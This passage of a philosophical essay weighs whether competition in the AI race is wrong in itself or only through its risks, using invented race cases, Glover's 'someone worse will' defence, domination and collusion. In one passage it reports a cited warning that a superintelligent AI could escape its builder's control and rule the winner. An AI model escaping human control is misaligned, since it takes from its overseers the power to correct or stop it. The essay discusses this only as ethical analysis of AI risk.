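In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. A small advantage in the best models isn't the same as military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. And if AI did become powerful enough to make these unimportant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

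These questions cast more doubt on the idea of a race with a known finish and a single winner than on the claim that companies are hurrying to stay ahead of each other. Siegler (2026) says in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies don't like to call it a race in public, "but come on. It's a race." In August he compared the lull after the Hugging Face attack to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though he admitted that the AI companies had no such formal agreement. Amodei insists that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

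ChinaTalk compares the race to build frontier AI to cycling, which is a more exact comparison than a sprint. A cyclist riding close behind the leader meets less wind, so keeping up takes less effort. Similarly, an American company that publishes a new technique or releases a new model may speed up the Chinese companies behind it. In that respect, frontier AI isn't what Agmon calls parallel competition, because a leader that hurries can make its pursuers faster too.

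The table shows what the main participants object to and why.

| Who | What they object to | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV | The "logics" from which he wants AI freed | The spirit in which people build AI, and probably its dangers |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Having no means of slowing down if it becomes necessary | Effects: automated research may speed up AI unpredictably |
| Amodei | A race to the bottom, and authoritarian states leading | Effects: loss of control, misuse and tyranny |
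| OpenAI | A race with a sole winner, and superintelligence without safeguards | Effects: concentrated power and loss of human control |
| Karpf | Companies racing for money and setting their own limits | Effects, and who has the authority to decide |
| Russell and Sanders | The attempt to build superintelligence | Effects: possible catastrophe |
| Trump | Slowing down | Effects: losing to a rival and harming the industry |
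| Zuckerberg | An industry-wide slowdown | He thinks it unnecessary |
| *Global Times* | A slowdown on American terms | Unfairness to China, and American monopoly |

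## Whether the objection to competition adds anything to the case against racing

Most critics of racing would have few objections if racing were safe. A company that hurried to beat its rivals without endangering anyone would hardly worry Amodei or the employees who signed the open letter. The rivalry might still give someone a reason to complain. The actual race can't show whether it does, because it combines rivalry with danger, but imagined cases can separate the two.

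### Three imagined projects

A developer with no rivals builds a powerful AI system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. (All the figures in these cases are invented.) The danger comes from the technology, so no test or delay would reduce it.

In the matched race, two developers try to build the same system, and the government will allow only the one that finishes first to switch it on. The winner finishes on the day the lone developer would have finished, earns the same profit and brings the public the same benefits. The risk is 5%, the same as if the two developers worked together.

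In the avoidable race, the risk is also 5%, but only because each developer skips a year of testing for fear that the other will finish first. If they agreed to do the tests, the risk would fall to 2%.

| Case | Risk | Risk if the developers coordinated | Possible complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone developer | 5% | No one to coordinate with | Risk without consent |
| Matched race | 5% | 5% | Risk without consent, and perhaps rivalry |
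| Avoidable race | 5% | 2% | Risk without consent, needless extra danger, and perhaps rivalry |

In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million deaths on average, and a 2% chance to 160 million. The public in the avoidable race can therefore complain that the developers' failure to agree causes 240 million more deaths on average. This complaint is about results, and it would be just as strong if a lone developer had skipped the tests out of laziness. Only the matched race differs from the lone developer's project in rivalry alone, so if rivalry is objectionable in itself, the matched race must be more objectionable than the lone project.

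### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with the head of an AI company, who risks far more lives and has asked hardly anyone's permission.

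If the driver jumped without asking his passengers and landed safely, they would still have a complaint against him. Critics of competition are looking for an objection that holds even when nobody is hurt, and this complaint does, but it doesn't depend on competition, because the driver isn't racing anyone. The lone developer treats the public exactly as the driver treats his passengers, and people in the matched race have the same complaint, equally strong.

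It is harder to say whose consent a developer needs. Häggström doubts that each person should have a veto, because one refusal could then stop any project that affects many people, and technological progress would stop. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat the risks of AI as a central issue. That would be a great improvement, but voters in one country can't consent on behalf of people in another. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the human right to life, which people have whether or not they had a vote.

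Some level of risk must be tolerable, since even crossing a street could conceivably lead to a global disaster. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development for a risk of extinction below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. By that standard, coordination would bring the avoidable race only to the limit of what is acceptable. Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, 35 releases would make extinction slightly more likely than not. Competition may lead companies to release more models, but that is again an objection to the danger.

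Rivalry between countries can also weaken public control. Voters could order a lone developer to stop, but they have no authority over a competitor abroad. This is a serious objection to an international race, but it doesn't apply to the matched race, in which one government licenses both developers and could refuse both.

### What critics of competition could say about the matched race

Suppose the head of one developer wants above all to be remembered as the man who got there first. Fredericks would call this an exclusionary desire, and Rousseau would have recognised it. We may think less of him for it, but the rivalry and the risk would stay the same if the company replaced him with someone who cared only about curing diseases. The head of a developer with no rivals might be just as vain and dream of outshining Edison.

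Many people in a race are probably more afraid than vain, and want to get ahead as a precaution, as Kant described. Much of what companies and governments say about AI fits that description, which makes their motive easier to forgive. But both sides could satisfy a wish not to be under anyone, so that wish can't by itself justify trying to get above the other side.

The wish to win matters more in the avoidable race. Someone who puts people in danger owes them a reason. Skipping the tests brings the public the benefits a year earlier, which is some reason, since some patients can't wait a year. The race also decides which company becomes famous, but that gives the people at risk no reason to accept any danger.

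Hussain's objection to disregard gives a different result. Every advance by one developer in the matched race brings the other closer to failure, so each has reason to disregard the other's loss, as the two physicists did. But the losing company loses mostly money. Its engineers can find other work, and an investor who owns shares in both companies may lose nothing. If setting these companies against each other is a fault, it is a small one compared with a 5% chance that everyone dies.

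His stricter limit, on setting people against each other for survival, looks more promising, but the developers in the matched race aren't rivals for survival. They live or die together, whoever wins, whereas in the emperor's arena one man's escape takes away the other's chance to escape.

A defender of Hussain could answer that a race gives developers a reason to disregard everyone else's survival. Suppose that in the matched race, one test, which takes a month, reduces the risk from 10% to 5%. Both developers run it, although either could take the lead by skipping it. The risk is the same as before, but the public's lives now depend on developers whom the rules reward for neglecting public safety. The public could complain about such rules, as the two friends in the physics department could, even if nobody acts on the reasons the rules give.

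This is probably the best case for an objection that still holds when the risks are equal, but it isn't specific to competition. If investors promised the lone developer a large bonus for finishing by Christmas, he would have the same reason to skip the test. Hussain himself raised this difficulty for Cohen.

Hussain's theory also fits a race between companies better than one between countries. He judges a society's rules, not what firms do under them, so a country's citizens could fault its laws on property and investment for a race between companies. It is much less clear which rules set the United States and China against each other. He also assumes that people understand and obey the rules, and leaves less ideal circumstances for another time, so the theory does not cover a country that races because it expects its rival to cheat.

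Even where the theory applies, it gives the complaint to the wrong people, namely the competitors. Suppose the emperor had built his arena so badly that the struggle for the exit might bring down the stands. The spectators' complaint would be that he had endangered them, not that he had set two men against each other. Most people at risk from AI are like these spectators, except that they didn't choose to be there.

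It is also unclear what solidarity the competitors owe each other. A company has no body or life to protect, although its employees do. Hussain mentions a "community of nations", which people belong to without choosing to, but doesn't explain what its members must care about. Maurice would have said that Americans and Chinese belong to one family. Someone who thinks countries owe each other only peace and honest dealing could find nothing wrong with a safe race between them.

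### When the prize is power over others

A safe race could still be objectionable if the winner could rule the losers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the view that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every mental task. People who hold this view usually assume that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race needs a clear finishing line like this, so they say there is no race for GDP. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes American advocates of racing as asking how American values can dominate the world's future.

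The obvious objection to such a prize is domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could mistreat him at any time. Similarly, a country that could disarm all the others at will would dominate them even if it left them alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a moral case for racing must assume that the world would be much better off if one side won. Someone might believe, for example, that a democracy would be less likely to abuse its power. That may be a good reason to prefer that the democracy win, but it doesn't answer people who object to being under anyone's power.

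This objection also applies to a lone developer. If a company with no competitors built AGI and took control of the world's armies, the people it ruled would have the same complaint as the losers of a race. If the two developers in the matched race competed only for profits, nobody would have that complaint. So the problem is the power at stake, and competition may even protect people from it as long as nobody wins.

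Rivalry gives each competitor the excuse that it only wants to avoid being dominated. This is a reason to keep the other from winning, perhaps by agreement or deterrence, but it justifies winning only if nothing else would work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn that a superintelligent AI could escape the winner's control and end up ruling the winner too. The other dangers they describe, being overtaken by a rival and starting a war, are also bad results, so their case doesn't require the claim that competing is wrong in itself.

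### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Companies and governments that admit the dangers of AI often say that someone worse would build it if they didn't. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover tested a similar defence in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the job if he refuses it.

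Glover observes that this defence would excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, because someone else will always take the job. Yet he thinks it is hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts mainly by their consequences.

Glover first deals with the weaker excuse that one person makes only a tiny difference. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no single bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, if a hundred researchers each bring a dangerous system forward by three or four days, together they bring it forward by about a year, and none of them can excuse their part by saying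 that a few days don't matter.

This doesn't answer the scientist, who says that someone else would do exactly the same work. Glover replies by looking for side effects. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research, his colleagues may come to think less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. But if he has no influence, a large family to support and little hope of another job, the balance may still favour taking the post.

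The defence is therefore more convincing from a junior engineer than from a leading AI company. Glover remarks that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have had enormous influence, and a company at the front of the field has similar influence. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about an imagined company that might mistreat emulated human minds because its competitors would do so anyway. If every company reasons like this, they create the competition they fear. The paper calls the ethics of technological races "vexed" and doesn't treat this point as decisive, but it says the front runner has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race.

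The defence leaves out how our choice may affect the rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing with a payoff table in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If our choice doesn't affect the rival's, racing gets us more whatever the rival does. But suppose the rival will certainly race if we do, and may hold back if we hold back. Racing then gets us 2, while holding back gets us, on average, 3 multiplied by the chance that the rival also holds back, so holding back is better if that chance is above two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but they do argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

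Racing may not even benefit the racer. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026), the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven argues that a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interest under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions now hold as a separate question. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also denies that going fast is clearly good for the people who do it, however hard they are racing. If AI would harm whoever gets it first, as the wooden horse harmed Troy, a country gains nothing by winning the race and can hardly claim that it needed to put its neighbours at risk.

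Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover calls this attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's statement that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by the principle but is sceptical of it, because he thinks it can lead them to put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. He compares them to an old woman in Dostoevsky whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

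Glover's strongest case comes from Bernard Williams, who imagined a traveller in South America finding soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If he shoots one himself, the soldiers will free the rest. Glover thinks he should, even if we would admire his reluctance. A company that joins a race to keep out a worse company makes a similar claim, but it is much less certain of saving anyone, and it stands to make a lot of money. Its entry may also make the other companies hurry, whereas the traveller's choice doesn't encourage the soldiers to take more captives.

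### Joining a race to slow it

Anthropic's defence is more ambitious, since Amodei thinks that a company near the front can get its rivals to adopt safer practices. How much safer the rivals have to become depends on how much risk the company itself adds. Suppose a careless company would create a 6% risk of catastrophe if it were the only developer. A careful company then joins, with a system that carries a 3% risk of its own. If both systems go into use and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 8.8%. To bring the total back down to 6%, the careful company has to get the careless one to cut its risk from 6% to about 3.1%, which is almost as low as its own.

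The calculation changes if only the first system to be finished matters. If the careful company has an even chance of finishing first, the risk is 4.5%, halfway between 3% and 6%, even if the rival learns nothing from it. That advantage shrinks if the added pressure makes the careless company's system riskier, and it is gone if that system's risk reaches 9%. Joining therefore makes most sense if the first company to finish shuts out all the others, but that is also when the winner is most likely to dominate everyone else.

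Glover's scientist similarly considers taking the weapons job and working just hard enough to keep it, so that the research goes slowly. Glover warns that he would have to deceive people constantly, that the habit might spread to the rest of his life, and that he might come to despise himself. A company that openly says it wants to influence how fast the field moves avoids most of the deceit, but it still has to satisfy investors who expect it to keep up. Its decision to postpone a model is some evidence that it is sincere, though it had a model to postpone only because it had joined the race.

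A constraint against competing wouldn't settle whether joining the race is permissible. Few people would strongly object to running one harmless contest to prevent five others. They would object far more to risking people's lives without their consent to prevent others from doing the same. If anything forbids a careful company from joining the race, it is more likely a constraint against endangering people, which would also forbid the lone developer's project.

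If companies agree to slow down and one secretly carries on, it wrongs its competitors. Glover thinks someone who stops helping to push a car treats the others unfairly because they have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of teaching notes, replies that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. On that view, the cheating company would owe its rivals an apology even if its secret project had been perfectly safe. But the wrong is breaking the agreement, so a company that competed openly with no agreement in force wouldn't have committed it.

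### When outsiders bear the costs

People in competitive roles are allowed to do things to each other that would otherwise be wrong. A boxer may hit his opponent but not spectators, and a company may take its rival's customers but not poison the people in its rival's town. Heath's defence of such roles depends on their benefits to outsiders. AI companies can rely on that defence when they cut prices or hire away each other's engineers. It doesn't cover a 5% risk to the public, which is much more like pollution than like a lost sale.

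A company might answer that AI could also benefit outsiders by curing their diseases. This is a better defence than appealing to its role, but the people who gain most aren't always those who risk most. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 5% risk for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child might not. Even if the total benefits exceed the total risks, the company has to explain why it may make that choice for the child.

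A rival's decision to skip safety tests doesn't make it permissible for a company to skip them too. The company would be acting like the employer in Hughes's case who stops paying overtime because a competitor has, except that the public stands to lose far more than wages.

Engineers can't pass all of this responsibility to their employers either. According to *Excuses, excuses*, a peer-reviewed article on the professional identity of AI developers, the market treats them as central to the business of AI but marginal as moral agents, and lets them build AI without thinking about their own responsibilities. The article calls this morally unjustifiable. An engineer with little power to change a project may deserve less blame for it, but his lack of power doesn't make the project safe.

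### Collusion and monopoly

Adam Smith warned in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that when people in the same trade meet, the conversation often ends in "a conspiracy against the public". Members of a cartel want each other to prosper, they don't take each other's customers, and none of them has to disregard a rival's loss. Their customers pay higher prices as a result, so solidarity between competitors can be bad for everyone else.

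Collusion can also make products dirtier or more dangerous. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Each company could have sold cleaner cars, but the agreement removed the pressure to do so. AI companies that agree to slow down could protect their profits by delaying useful products, or by adopting safety rules that they already meet and newcomers can't afford to.

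In the avoidable race, an agreement to do the year of tests is easier to defend, because it reduces the public's risk from 5% to 2%. But the companies' word isn't enough to distinguish it from a cartel, so outsiders would need to check that the tests took place. The agreement should cover only what makes people safer, leaving the companies to compete on price and quality. Competition law could allow such an agreement without letting the companies divide up customers.

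Ending the rivalry altogether would have larger disadvantages. If the government gave the whole project to one company, no competitor could expose its mistakes, dissatisfied employees would have no rival to move to, and the public would depend on it completely. The matched race may therefore be better than the lone developer's project, since it has the same risk but keeps two companies, at least until one of them wins. Someone who objects to the rivalry would have to show that it is bad enough to outweigh these advantages.

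### What would follow from a separate objection

Even apart from any danger, there may be something wrong with setting the two developers against each other. If so, that would be a reason, when nothing else was at stake, to prefer a joint project or to assign the work to one developer by lottery. Because Hussain's objection is to the rules, the duty to act on it would fall mainly on the people who set them, such as legislators and the officials who license the winner. An engineer at one of the companies could accept the objection and keep working there.

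The objection would also direct attention to what the winner gets. Applied to AI, Hussain's remedy of lowering the stakes might mean guaranteeing every country access to new medicines, whoever discovers them, and preventing any company or government from gaining the power to rule the others. Competitors would then have less to fear from losing, and so less reason to skip tests. People who care only about results could support these measures for that reason, without deciding whether rivalry is wrong in itself.

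Even if competition is wrong in itself, we couldn't infer from that how fast anyone should go. Two companies could take fifty years over their work, do every test, and still be rivals, and a single worldwide project could rush ahead without a rival. If the government merged the two developers in the matched race, the rivalry would end, but everyone would still face a 5% chance of dying.
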